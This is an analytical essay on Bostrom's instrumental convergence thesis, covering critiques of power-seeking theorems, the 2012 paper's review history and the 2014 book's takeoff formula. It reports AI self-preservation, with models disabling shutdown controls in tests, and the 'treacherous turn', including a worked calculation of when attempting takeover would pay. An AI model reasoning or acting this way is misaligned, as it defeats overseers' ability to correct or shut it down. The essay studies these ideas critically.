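In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied how training proceeded on one narrow task, hoping to find a model that learned the task just as well but behaved better elsewhere. They found no strong examples, but somebody may still find one, since they tried only some of the possible schedules on a single task. They also found that a model's internal activity on a test question before the narrow training could help predict how well it would behave on that question afterwards. So the new values depended partly on what the model was already like, which a developer cannot choose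 freely at the last stage of training.

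## The 2012 paper's claim that different goals lead to the same dangerous means

In the rest of the 2012 paper, Bostrom argues that people could predict some of what a superintelligence would do, even if it could have almost any final goal. A machine whose goal is to make paperclips and a machine whose goal is to calculate the digits of pi would both get further with more energy, more computers and nobody trying to switch them off.

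Bostrom calls this claim the instrumental convergence thesis. It holds that some intermediate goals would help an agent achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He names five: survival, keeping the same final goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. He expects the prediction to work best for very intelligent agents, because they are less likely to overlook a useful means. But he doesn't think anyone could predict how a superintelligence would pursue these goals, since it might use methods nobody else had thought of.

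### The five goals and their exceptions

An agent whose goal extends into the future can usually do more to achieve it if it still exists then, so it has a reason to survive even if it places no value on its own life. Bostrom adds that a program that can copy itself might not mind losing a particular copy, as long as something with the same goal survived.

Keeping its final goal is therefore more basic for such an agent than survival. Bostrom had already argued in 2003 that a machine would keep its goal, and now he lists exceptions:

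- An agent might change its goal to win trust. If others can inspect its goals, and will only make deals with someone who values keeping promises for their own sake, it may pay to become that sort of agent.
- Others might care what its goals are, and it might want to please or frustrate them.
- It might have a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming compassionate.
- It might delete part of a complicated goal that takes up a lot of memory and hardly ever affects a decision.

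People sometimes change their goals deliberately too. Someone who doesn't much like children may decide to have one, knowing that they will come to value the child for its own sake.

Greater intelligence and more information usually lead to better decisions, but acquiring them takes time, memory and processing power. An agent with reliable advisers might not need them, and some agents might prefer not to know certain things. Bostrom's example of giving up intelligence is the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its brain. He thinks intelligence would be most valuable to an agent with a fairly open-ended goal and a chance of becoming the first superintelligence, because the agent could then shape the future as it liked.

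Better technology gets more out of the same materials. Whether a technology is better depends on who is judging, though, and the handloom weavers who opposed mechanised looms may have had good reasons. Bostrom expects a singleton, an agent with no serious rivals, to want any technology that helps it reshape the world. Even a singleton might avoid inventions that require too many resources, or that could help rebels if its control broke down.

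Bostrom's most ambitious argument is that a machine could have reason to acquire vast resources even if it had nobody to impress, whereas people often accumulate wealth for status. With advanced enough technology, it could turn matter and energy into almost anything it wanted. By launching a single spacecraft that makes copies of itself, it could gradually collect resources from much of the observable universe. Even a machine that cared only about its home planet could use the extra resources to plan better and to defend the planet. The argument is weaker for an agent that can't collect resources easily, or whose rivals have already taken them. Bostrom concedes that if a superintelligence suspects there are others, its reasons become complicated in ways that nobody fully understands.

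Many of these exceptions apply to agents that have rivals, advisers or tight budgets. A lone superintelligence would have none of these, so the thesis is most convincing for the kind of agent that worries Bostrom most.

### An agent that wants 32 paperclips

In a footnote, Bostrom argues that even a machine with a modest goal might seek unlimited resources. He imagines an agent whose final goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can't be completely certain that it counted correctly or that every paperclip meets the specification. Checking leaves some doubt, so it acquires more resources to keep checking.

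As an invented example, suppose success is worth 1 to the agent and failure 0, and the agent starts out 99.9% sure of success. Each check removes nine-tenths of the remaining chance of failure. The first check then adds 0.0009 to the agent's expected score, the second 0.00009 and the third 0.000009, so the gains shrink quickly but never reach zero.

The agent keeps checking only under certain assumptions:

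1. **It maximises expected utility.** It always picks the option with the highest average value, weighting each possible outcome by its probability. An agent that was content with 99.9% could stop at once.
2. **Checking costs it nothing.** If each check cost it just 0.00001, it would stop after the second.
3. **It has nothing better to do.** If it wanted even slightly to use the resources for something else, it would eventually switch to that.

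Delay works against some goals. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow imagines a machine that wants only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. It has no reason to gather resources first, because that would make the milk late.

The paperclip example shows that a machine with a small goal can still have a large effect on the world. But a tiny penalty for each check is enough to stop the machine from endlessly checking its work, so designers who could choose its goals precisely could probably avoid this particular problem.

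### What Bostrom took from Omohundro

The American computer scientist Steve Omohundro had published most of these ideas four years earlier. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), he argued that an AI with a harmless goal could still be harmful unless people designed it carefully. He put the paper online in November 2007, and it appeared in the proceedings of the first conference on artificial general intelligence, held in Memphis in March 2008.

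Omohundro's best-known example is a chess-playing robot. It can't play if it is turned off, so it has a reason to stop people from turning it off. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, wrote that his nine-year-old nephew easily understood this, although audience members at some of his lectures had stood up "red in the face" to object.

Omohundro expected advanced AIs to improve themselves, protect themselves and their goals, and acquire resources and use them efficiently. Bostrom's list is very similar, though he makes technology a separate item that overlaps with using resources efficiently. Bostrom had suggested on the Extropians mailing list in 1999 that a machine might want the atoms in people's bodies, but Omohundro worked out a general argument.

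Bostrom dropped Omohundro's word "drive", which meant any tendency that will be present unless someone counteracts it. He thought it suggested a psychological urge, and pointed out that nobody has a "drive" to fill out a tax return, even though most people have good reasons to do it. He also made the claim more cautious. Omohundro expected the drives in sufficiently advanced AI systems "of any design", whereas Bostrom wrote of "many" agents and listed exceptions.

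The third change concerns rationality. Omohundro thought self-improving AIs would turn themselves into something like the perfectly rational agents of economics, with explicit utility functions (scores for how good each outcome is). A common argument for this is that a bookmaker could offer an agent with inconsistent beliefs a set of bets certain to lose it money. Bostrom replies that an agent that doesn't expect to meet such a bookmaker, or that refuses to bet, would lose little from a few inconsistencies. He may well be right, but allowing for such agents makes his thesis harder to prove, because most of the formal work on it assumes rational ones.

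Bostrom credits Omohundro in a footnote, which calls two of Omohundro's papers "pioneering" and says "the underlying idea is the same". He adds that his own treatment also differs in more substantial ways, but doesn't list them. The credit is generous, but readers who skip the footnotes could think the idea is Bostrom's.

### Cooperation that might not last

Bostrom ends the paper by combining the two theses. Intelligence doesn't determine goals, so people can't assume that a superintelligence would care about them. They also can't assume that a machine whose only goal was to calculate pi would leave them alone, because very different goals make the same means useful. In many situations the machine would have a reason to acquire unlimited resources and eliminate threats. Bostrom notes that people might be threats and are certainly physical resources.

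Such a machine might behave well for a long time, since people might be able to arrange things so that helping them was its best way to calculate more digits. But if it came to expect more digits from destroying humanity, Bostrom says, its behaviour "would instantly take a sinister turn". So a machine's good behaviour while it is too weak to do otherwise is poor evidence of what it would do with more power.

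A machine's incentive to try to take over depends on its goal. Suppose a machine expects to calculate a trillion digits if it cooperates, a thousand trillion if it tries to take over and succeeds, and none if it tries and fails. It would do better on average by trying whenever its chance of success was above one in a thousand. But if the agent that wants 32 paperclips already has a 99.9% chance of getting them by cooperating, and a failed takeover would leave it with none, it would need a better than 99.9% chance of success to justify trying. The warning is therefore much more worrying for machines with open-ended goals.

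### Whether agents would pursue everything useful

Several philosophers have objected to the way Bostrom infers what an agent would do from what would help it. Gallow points out that a billion dollars would help most people achieve their goals, but few try to become billionaires, because of the time it would take and the chance of failure. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, makes a similar point about robbing a bank. The money would be useful, but most people also care about fairness and other people.

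Thorstad adds that people sometimes pursue a little power without wanting to rule the world. To show that AI would cause a catastrophe, one would have to show that many agents would seek enough power to permanently take control of humanity's future, not just that they would seek some. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) similarly argues that even if survival helps an agent with one of its goals, it may not help with all of them taken together. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that Bostrom first needs to explain what it means to "promote" a goal.

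A paperclip maker has no competing values to hold it back, so the bank example doesn't apply to it. But the argument then depends on people building machines with such single-minded goals, and the instrumental convergence thesis doesn't show that they will.

### The power-seeking theorems

Some researchers have tried to prove that agents would seek power. The best-known attempt is a 2021 paper by Alexander Turner and colleagues, which Thorstad sets out in detail. The theorems are about an agent that moves between a finite number of states and collects a reward in each. The agent's power in a state s is roughly how well it could expect to do from there if it acted perfectly:

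Power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average of [V(s) − R(s)]

V(s) is the highest total reward the agent can get starting from s. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for s itself, because power concerns the future. The number γ, between 0 and 1, measures the agent's patience, and the fraction in front keeps the result finite when the agent is very patient. The formula then averages over the reward functions the agent might have.

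Turner and colleagues proved that a state with more options gives an agent at least as much power as one with fewer under "most" reward functions, and that moving towards more options tends to be the best choice. They use "most" to mean that if you swap a set of rewards between the states in every possible way, at least as many of the resulting reward functions favour more options as favour fewer.

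In a simplified case of shutdown, a patient agent can either turn itself off for good or enter a room where it can settle in any of three states. There are 24 ways to assign the rewards 3, 2, 1 and 0 to the four outcomes. Being off gets the highest reward in only 6 of them, so in the other 18 the agent does better by staying on. Turner and colleagues conjectured that very patient agents would also tend to gather resources at the expense of others, but they didn't prove this. Later theorems extended their approach to many kinds of agents that don't choose perfectly.

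Thorstad's *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024) had already criticised such theorems, and the 2026 paper makes three objections to this one. One is that the theorems are about the wrong thing, because an agent that avoids shutdown need not want to disempower anybody, and "power" in Turner and colleagues' sense would be just as useful to an agent that wanted to save the whales.

Another objection uses a hypothetical called Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can never leave. If designers replaced the single "off" state with a large enough Dreamland, the theorems would imply that most reward functions favour going there. Either this is an easy way to make AI safe, or a sensible agent would treat the states in Dreamland as much the same as being off, in which case counting states is not a good way to predict what agents do.

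Thorstad's most important objection is that swapping rewards around provides little evidence of the goals an agent is likely to have. A decent person might value helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Someone with those numbers swapped would prefer to rob her, but it isn't just luck that the decent person prefers to help. Adding blackmail and murder to the list increases the number of combinations that favor crime without making the person any more likely to commit one. Similarly, developers don't choose an AI's goals by shuffling rewards at random.

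This is a good reason not to treat the theorems as a forecast, but it doesn't show that training produces safe goals. Thorstad thinks today's language models understand morality too well to take instructions disastrously literally. To illustrate this, Thorstad asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligence trying to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It said no, but this is weak evidence because a model with bad goals would also have a reason to say no.

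### What agents with random goals would do

Gallow asks what would follow if a superintelligence's goal were random. The superintelligence, called Sia, maximises expected utility, and nobody knows anything about its desires. On average, any possible future is as likely to please Sia as any other, and knowing how much it likes one future doesn't help anyone guess how much it likes another. If Sia makes a single choice between two actions, it is equally likely to prefer either.

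Gallow does find three biases. Sia is somewhat more likely to choose actions with predictable results, though Gallow has to assume that its desires follow a bell curve to show this. In many decisions Sia is more likely than not to keep its current desires, which supports one item on Bostrom's list. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* denies that rationality requires even this. Sia also tends to choose actions that allow more choices later. If someone offers it ten different prizes, one a day, and it can take only one, there is a one-in-ten chance that the first is its favourite, so it will usually wait.

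Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, greater intelligence, technology or resources. Keeping options open isn't the same as staying alive. If playing Russian roulette led to further choices and the safe option ended the game, Sia would often play. Gallow also warns that an outcome can be more likely than another and still be unlikely. People asked to pick a number up to a billion are more likely to choose 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they probably won't choose either. Gallow concludes that these biases at best weakly support Bostrom's view that catastrophe is the default outcome.

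This result arises partly because Sia's desires cover every detail of the future, including its own actions, so it might dislike taking the time to gather resources. The result for single choices also weakens the 2012 paper's claim less than it seems to, because agents pursue instrumental goals to be better placed for later choices.

The philosopher Christian Tarsney reaches a more favourable conclusion in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*. Tarsney also assumes an agent that maximises expected utility and has random goals, but this agent cares only about final outcomes, not how it reaches them. It has more power when it can bring about a wider range of probabilities for those outcomes. Tarsney proves that if one option allows everything another does and more, the agent is more likely to choose it. If an option expands the agent's possibilities in every direction, as extra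 money might, the agent is practically certain to choose it. By this measure survival is usually worth having, because a living agent can still do nothing, as a dead one would, but also has other options.

Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank all of them and still predict what agents with random goals will choose. For example, an agent might face ten equally likely outcomes and have two options. The first lets it rule out any one outcome, leaving the others at about 11% each. The second lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 25%, leaving the others at about 8% each. An agent that hates one outcome and likes the rest equally will choose the first option, while an agent that likes only one outcome will choose the second. Ranking either option as more powerful would therefore fail to predict what one of the agents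 does.

Tarsney thinks the thesis predicts more when an agent has a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power. The ability to bring about almost any outcome is valuable to almost any such agent, which might make large sacrifices or take large risks to get it. The thesis would predict much less in a world of many powerful agents, where seeking power is dangerous and rarely succeeds. Bostrom's argument therefore depends heavily on his 2003 claim that the first superintelligence might have no rivals. Tarsney doesn't argue that real AIs will have random goals, or that more power for one agent always means less for another.

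### Tests on current AI models

Recent tests have found some AI models resisting shutdown or taking resources they weren't supposed to use, but researchers disagree about why. A model may have received conflicting instructions, may be playing a role in an obviously fictional story, or may realise that it is being tested. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that two critics, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, attributed one well-known case of shutdown resistance to conflicting instructions. In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) tried to avoid these problems by giving ten models ordinary office and computing tasks that could be completed properly or by a shortcut, such as disabling a shutdown control. The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or about 5%, and two Gemini models accounted for two-thirds of these. Blocking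 the proper route raised the rate by almost 16 percentage points, so models do seem more likely to take a shortcut when it is useful. But some of the shortcuts had little to do with survival or resources, and a model that breaks a rule to finish a task isn't necessarily planning to gain power. The tests also can't show what a superintelligence would do, since Bostrom expected instrumental reasons to have the most influence on agents much more intelligent than these models.

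## How the 2012 paper was invited, refereed and sourced

*The Superintelligent Will* came out of the Philosophy and Theory of Artificial Intelligence conference (PT-AI), held at Anatolia College in Thessaloniki, Greece, on 3 and 4 October 2011. It appeared the next year in *Minds and Machines*, an academic journal about AI, philosophy and the mind. Bostrom was working at Oxford by then, so the paper's Oxford address is accurate, unlike those he later added to his 1998 and 2002 papers.

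The 2012 paper appears to have a much stronger academic record than either of Bostrom's earlier papers on the danger. But the editor had invited Bostrom to contribute, and held a fellowship connected with an Oxford programme that Bostrom directed.

### An invitation from a colleague

The philosopher Vincent Müller organised the conference. Soon afterwards he surveyed AI researchers with Bostrom, and later he and Michael Cannon criticised the argument that superintelligence is dangerous. The PT-AI conference website lists three keynote speakers and ten other invited speakers, including Bostrom. Bostrom also sat on the thirty-member programme committee, though this is less significant because seven of the other nine invited speakers did too.

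The sponsorship matters more, because one sponsor was Oxford's Programme on the Impacts of Future Technology, which Bostrom directed from 2011 to 2014, according to his CV. The Oxford Martin School set up the programme with its own money in 2011, according to the school's *The Oxford Martin Programme on the Impacts of Future Technology*. Sandberg puts the school's funding at £1.2 million between 2012 and 2014, with another £225,000 from a private donor he doesn't name. Most of the programme's money therefore came from the school, which James Martin had endowed. It is unclear how much of it went to the conference.

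Müller had a post at Oxford as well as his chair in Thessaloniki. In *Report for “The Reasoner”*, Müller (2011) describes himself as a James Martin Fellow at Oxford, and Sandberg calls him "a key member of the FHI [Future of Humanity Institute] team" who joined because of the future-technology programme. According to a job advertisement for the programme, *James Martin Postdoctoral Research Fellowship*, it was based in the philosophy faculty and the FHI, and Bostrom directed it. Müller therefore seems to have edited a paper by the head of his programme, though he may not yet have joined it when he sent the invitation.

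There is no sign that anyone acted improperly. Bostrom was an obvious choice for a talk on superintelligence, and people in small fields often edit their colleagues' papers. But the invitation isn't independent evidence that philosophers outside Oxford admired his work.

Most of the 52 speakers were interested in subjects other than superintelligence. By Müller's account, much of the discussion was about what should replace the old theory that thinking is the manipulation of symbols. After the conference, the invited speakers held their own symposium on the central issues in the field. PT-AI's *Workshops* lists computation, representation, embodiment, ethics and consciousness among the suggested topics, but not superintelligence.

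### Two rounds of review

According to the website, the authors got through "two review stages". For ordinary speakers, the first was a review of an anonymous abstract of 500 to 1,000 words. The deadline in PT-AI's *Call for Papers* was 8 August 2011, with decisions promised by the end of the month. Müller calls this procedure "rigorous", but we can't learn much from it about Bostrom's paper, since the organisers had already invited him.

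The second round covered full papers and ran from 4 December 2011 to 15 January 2012. PT-AI's *Publication of Conference Papers* explains how it worked:

1. Authors uploaded their papers to a conference website.
2. Participants picked the papers they wanted to review, and Müller assigned others so that everybody got some feedback.
3. Each reviewer gave a score for or against publication, rated their own confidence from 0 to 4 and wrote some comments, for which "a few lines should normally suffice".
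4. Authors sent in their final versions by 31 January.

Müller warned that acceptance was not guaranteed, and said the reviews would help him to spot papers that were "not up to standards, after all". He also wanted to continue the conversations from the conference. The reviews offered useful criticism from people who knew the field, but the process was much less demanding than a good journal's refereeing. It wasn't really anonymous either. Müller kept the reviewers' names hidden mainly because turning off anonymity would have revealed who had written and reviewed the earlier abstracts. Anyone who had heard Bostrom speak in October would have recognised his paper in December.

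The timetable was for "all authors", so Bostrom's paper probably went through this round. He thanks "three anonymous referees". They could have been conference participants who wrote a few lines each, or specialists who wrote full reports at the request of Müller or the journal. Full reports from specialists would be much better evidence of scrutiny. Nobody has published the reports, so we can't tell what the referees objected to or what Bostrom changed. The paper has many of the qualifications that referees tend to ask for, such as the exceptions to each of the instrumental goals, but Bostrom could have added those without being asked.

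Müller had planned two special volumes of *Minds and Machines* for the invited papers, but only one appeared. The page for Volume 22 in dblp, a computer science bibliography, lists five papers in that special volume besides Müller's introduction, so eight of the thirteen keynote and invited speakers have nothing there. Müller may have turned some of them down, but invited speakers often never write up their talks, so their absence is weak evidence that he was strict.

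### The journal's standing

*Minds and Machines* is an established peer-reviewed journal that began in 1991. Its publisher, Springer, is one of the largest academic publishers. The cover of the special issue, *Theory and philosophy of AI* (Müller 2012), lists dozens of services that index the journal, including the Science Citation Index Expanded and The Philosopher's Index.

The journal's current policy is double-blind review, in which authors and referees don't learn each other's names. That wording may be quite new. It appeared in December 2025 on myhuiban's *Journal Information*, a page that copies journals' descriptions of themselves, but the July 2024 version included only a statement that all submissions would be "subject to review". So we can't assume that the journal used double-blind review in 2012, let alone for a guest editor's invited papers. The journal's recent citation figures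 are high for philosophy, but they date from a decade or more later, when far more people were writing about AI.

The journal's November 2012 issue is better evidence that it took this kind of work seriously. That issue has an article by Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom on how to control a superintelligence that only answers questions. Müller's special issue had come out in May, so the article presumably went through the journal's ordinary procedure.

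### Dreyfus on the first-step fallacy

Three of the other papers in the special issue are about how minds work. According to Müller's (2012) *Introduction*, Oron Shagrir asks which physical systems carry out computations sufficient for thought, Antoni Gomila and two colleagues ask what makes a mind systematic, and Kevin O'Regan explains a theory of conscious feeling. Müller groups Bostrom's paper with the remaining one, by Hubert Dreyfus, because both discuss machines surpassing human intelligence. He calls this idea "now acceptable". In his conference report he had described a "move towards respectability" for the subject and listed Dreyfus among the people discussing it, although Dreyfus thought the idea was close to a religion.

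Dreyfus, a Berkeley philosopher who had been attacking AI since the 1960s, wrote the paper that comes directly after Bostrom's, *A History of First Step Fallacies*. He takes the name of the fallacy from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who had noticed that AI researchers treated an early, limited success as the first step on a continuous path to the goal. Someone who climbs a hill can't conclude that they will reach the sky if they keep going, because there may be an obstacle ahead that more climbing won't overcome.

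Dreyfus thought AI had met such an obstacle at the start. Its founders tried to reduce thinking to features, rules and representations, unknowingly turning rationalist philosophy into a research programme and taking on its mistakes. He therefore saw no reason to believe that anyone was making progress towards AI, or that AI was even possible.

Judging by his references, Dreyfus had in mind Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two of the founders of AI, and Douglas Lenat, who led the CYC project that Bostrom had also doubted in 1998. He also cites magazine and newspaper articles on the singularity and its best-known prophet, Ray Kurzweil, but he doesn't cite Bostrom. Dreyfus thought that people who were waiting for the singularity were materialists who hoped to escape death by becoming digital, and he advised them to accept that they have bodies and will die. The remark about death might apply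 to Bostrom as a transhumanist, but he doesn't discuss living forever in the 2012 paper.

The first-step fallacy doesn't threaten the 2012 paper's two theses either. They are about what goals a superintelligence would have if somebody built one, so they could be true even if nobody ever did. The objection applies to an earlier step in Bostrom's case, the claim that people may well build superintelligence. It has some force against his 1998 forecast, which was much more precise about hardware than about software, but Dreyfus's comparison with the sky seems to me to misrepresent that forecast's logic.

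The brain is proof that matter can be intelligent, and Bostrom expected researchers to learn its methods or copy it outright. Progress since 2012 also counts against Dreyfus's claim that AI had made none. But the systems responsible learn from examples instead of following hand-written rules, which partly vindicates his criticism of the early researchers.

James Moor, another keynote speaker, described an opposite mistake at the same conference. Müller reports that Moor used the term "last step fallacy" for refusing to start on the ethics of robots because nobody knows whether fully responsible machines will ever exist. Bostrom had made much the same point in his reply to his critics in *Futures*.

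Bostrom's colleagues later examined Dreyfus's criticism of AI. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) used it as one of five test cases for judging predictions, alongside Steve Omohundro's paper on AI drives.

### The 22 references

Bostrom cites 22 works in the 2012 paper:

- six by academic philosophers, namely two books by Derek Parfit and articles by David Chalmers, David Lewis, Neil Sinhababu and Michael Smith
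- four of his own, including a report on brain emulation with Sandberg
- three by Omohundro
- four by writers connected with the Singularity Institute, namely two by Eliezer Yudkowsky and one each by Peter de Blanc and Carl Shulman
- one by Alexander Chislenko in *Extropy Online*
- one by Daniel Dewey on how a machine could learn what to value
- three others, namely a standard AI textbook, a collection on the psychology of attitudes and Joseph Weizenbaum's 1976 book on computers and human reason

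Bostrom cited no articles from philosophy journals in 2003, but in 2012 he cited two from *Mind* and one from the *Philosophical Review*, which are among the most prestigious in the subject. He makes little use of them. A single footnote lists Lewis, Smith and Sinhababu as defenders of Hume's theory of motivation, and Bostrom names none of its critics.

Bostrom cites philosophers mostly in the first half of the paper, on intelligence and goals, and futurists mostly in the second, on instrumental goals. Five of the six works by philosophers are in the first half, and the sixth, by Chalmers, is a "see also" in the footnote about Omohundro. Omohundro, Shulman, de Blanc and Chislenko all appear in the second half. Bostrom cites Shulman on agents that change their goals so that others will trust them, and de Blanc on what happens to a machine's goal when its model of the world changes. Yudkowsky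 is the main exception. Bostrom quotes him in the first half on old science-fiction magazine covers, where monsters carry off women in torn dresses as if an alien would find them attractive.

Of the eight works by Omohundro, the Singularity Institute writers and Chislenko, four had academic publishers:

| Work | Publisher |
|---|---|
| Omohundro's 2008 conference paper on AI drives | IOS Press |
| Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter on AI and global risk | Oxford University Press |
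| Yudkowsky's 2011 conference paper on values | Springer |
| Omohundro's chapter on rational AI, then forthcoming | Springer |

Bostrom had co-edited the Oxford volume that contains Yudkowsky's chapter. Of the other four, three were unpublished manuscripts and one was Chislenko's web article. None of the eight had appeared in an academic journal.

By then the two groups were becoming harder to tell apart. Moor co-edited the Springer book that would contain Omohundro's forthcoming chapter, along with one by Muehlhauser and Helm, who worked at the Singularity Institute. Dewey is also hard to place. Sandberg says FHI hired Armstrong and Dewey in 2011 and 2012, but it is unclear where Dewey was working when he wrote the paper Bostrom cites.

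Bostrom does not cite his own 2002 and 2003 papers on the danger of superintelligence, even though he reuses some of the 2003 paper's ideas. Once again, he does not cite I. J. Good either.

On 3 April 2012, before the special issue came out, Philosophical Disquisitions' *Bostrom on Superintelligence and Orthogonality* (2012) introduced the paper by describing its subject as "the core research topic of the folks over at the Singularity Institute" in California.

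### The people Bostrom thanks

Besides the referees, Bostrom thanks nine people for comments and discussion. Armstrong, Sandberg and Toby Ord were colleagues at FHI. Rebecca Roache, a philosopher, had written several pieces with Bostrom. Owain Evans attended a seminar at the institute in May 2012 and had a research grant there by 2015, but his affiliation when he commented is unclear. Luke Muehlhauser worked at the Singularity Institute and wrote an article with Bostrom the following year. The affiliations of the other three, Grant Bartley, Lisa Makros and Brian Rabkin, are also unclear.

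Sandberg is the only one of the nine whom Bostrom had also thanked in 1998, when at least four of his five commenters came from the Extropians list. By 2012 he could get comments from colleagues, some of whom he had hired. Unlike most people on the list, most of these colleagues were professional academics, but they were no more likely to think the whole subject was a mistake.

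## The argument of the 2014 book Superintelligence

In *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* (2014), Bostrom combined the claims of his earlier papers into one long argument and added several new ones. He concluded that an existential catastrophe is a plausible default outcome of building a superintelligence, meaning roughly what would happen if people went ahead without first working out how to control it. The argument has about eight steps:

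1. Machines much smarter than people are possible, and somebody will probably build one. (From the 1998 paper.)
2. Once machines reach roughly human level, they will probably go far beyond it within a few years at most. (Bostrom had said this in 1998 and 2003, but the book's model of how it would happen is new.)
3. The first project to get there could gain a big enough lead to take control of the world. (He had suggested this on the Extropians list in 1997 and briefly in the 2003 paper. The detailed argument is new.)
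4. A superintelligence could have almost any final goal. (From the 2012 paper.)
5. Most final goals would give it reasons to protect itself and acquire resources. (From the 2012 paper.)
6. A machine with bad goals might behave well until it was too strong to stop. (The 2012 paper has a few sentences on this. The book names it the "treacherous turn" and develops it.)
7. Many goals that sound harmless would be disastrous if a superintelligence pursued them. (The 2002 and 2003 papers have examples. The book sorts them into types.)
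8. Nobody knows how to give a machine safe goals, and people need to find out before the first superintelligence exists. (Mostly new.)

In the book, Bostrom hardly changed his claims about what a superintelligence would want. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)* (2014) found little difference between the book's case for the orthogonality thesis and the 2012 paper's. A machine with strange goals would cause a catastrophe only if nobody could stop it or give it better goals. Most of the book's new material is about why people might fail to do either.

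### The growth formula

Bostrom calls the passage from roughly human-level machines to superintelligence a "takeoff". A fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. He thinks a slow takeoff is unlikely, and he explains why with a formula:

Rate of change of intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort put into improving the system, whether by people or by the system itself. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort it takes to raise the system's intelligence by one unit. The formula is nearly true by definition, so the main question is what values to give these two quantities.

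Suppose the machine does all the work of improving itself, so that optimisation power equals its intelligence, I. Let I start at 1 and let k be one year. The result then depends entirely on how recalcitrance behaves:

| Recalcitrance | Growth equation | I after t years | After 6 months | After 1 year | After 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls as intelligence rises (k/I) | dI/dt = I²/k | 1/(1 − t) | 2 | infinite | no value |
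| Stays constant (k) | dI/dt = I/k | eᵗ | 1.6 | 2.7 | 7.4 |
| Rises with intelligence (kI) | dI/dt = 1/k | 1 + t | 1.5 | 2 | 3 |

If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially and doubles about every 0.69 years. If recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, each improvement makes the next one easier, and intelligence becomes infinite after one year. Nothing real can become infinite, so the model must break down before then. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, the machine's growing skill only offsets the growing difficulty, so its intelligence rises by the same amount every year.

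Smaller changes in recalcitrance make less difference. If it falls only slightly, as k/I^0.1, intelligence still becomes infinite, but only after ten years. If it rises slightly, as k × I^0.1, intelligence never becomes infinite but still grows about a thousandfold in those ten years. So critics who argue that recalcitrance will rise don't refute Bostrom unless they also show that it will rise steeply.

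In Bostrom's example, people and the machine both contribute to improving the machine. People's effort stays constant, and by itself would double the machine's intelligence every 18 months. The machine contributes as much as people do at first, and more as it improves. Bostrom also assumes that recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises. Under these assumptions, the machine's intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

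Bostrom's evidence for falling recalcitrance is the history of computing. He supposes that a system's capacity doubles every 18 months, roughly the historical pace of Moore's law with some help from better software, while the effort going into it stays about the same. The same effort then produces bigger and bigger gains, so each unit of gain must be getting easier.

### Thorstad's case against an explosion

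Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues that Bostrom and other philosophers have not given nearly enough evidence for growth this fast. The "singularity hypothesis" is the claim that self-improving machines will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Thorstad considers this an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence, and gives several reasons to expect growth to slow down:

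- **Good ideas get harder to find.** Research is like fishing in a pond where the easiest fish go first. In the 1950s a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs. By the 2000s it led to less than one.
- **One slow part can hold up everything else.** If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a program's work but not the rest, the whole program can only become ten times faster. Improving hardware also means opening mines and building factories, which takes time.
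- **Physics sets limits.** The transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom.
- **Intelligence grows more slowly than computing power.** In chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and the modelling of oil reservoirs, exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear improvements.

Thorstad also thinks Bostrom has misread the history of computing. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but it would be odd to say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. The effort also grew. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of chip research fell by a factor of eighteen, and companies kept Moore's law going only by spending far more on research.

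The fall in productivity weakens Bostrom's argument less than it seems to. Doubling the number of transistors took about eighteen times as much effort in 2014 as it had when a doubling added only thousands of them, but by 2014 a doubling added billions. The effort per extra transistor had therefore fallen enormously, and Bostrom's formula uses effort per unit, not per doubling. Thorstad's figure counts against Bostrom only if each doubling of hardware adds about the same amount of intelligence. Results in chess and weather forecasting suggest that it does, so Thorstad needs both pieces of evidence.

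How one measures intelligence also matters, and there is no agreed scale. Chess ratings illustrate the problem. A player rated 400 points above an opponent can expect to score about ten times as much as that opponent, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds of winning. Thorstad reasonably asks defenders of the hypothesis to say what they are measuring, but the same question applies to his claim that growth has been linear.

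Bostrom gives other reasons to expect low recalcitrance, and Thorstad's replies to these are more convincing. One reason is that a programmer might be a single insight away from superintelligence. This is possible, but Bostrom has no evidence for it. Another is that a machine could improve quickly by absorbing everything in the Library of Congress. Thorstad replies that humanity already has the Library of Congress, and it "has only taken us so far". Developers have since trained AI systems on a large part of the internet, and the systems became much more capable, but this took years rather than days.

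Defenders of an intelligence explosion can accept that ideas are getting harder to find and still answer the objection. If AI does the research, better AI means more researchers, and their number could grow faster than the difficulty does. If doubling the total research effort more than doubles the software's quality, each doubling in quality will come sooner than the last. If quality less than doubles, progress will slow unless something else, such as more computing power, makes up the difference. Thorstad acknowledges that many models of explosive growth already include diminishing returns.

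Progress could also be very fast despite bottlenecks. If they limited it to ten times today's speed, a decade of progress would still take only a year.

### Measurements from 2026

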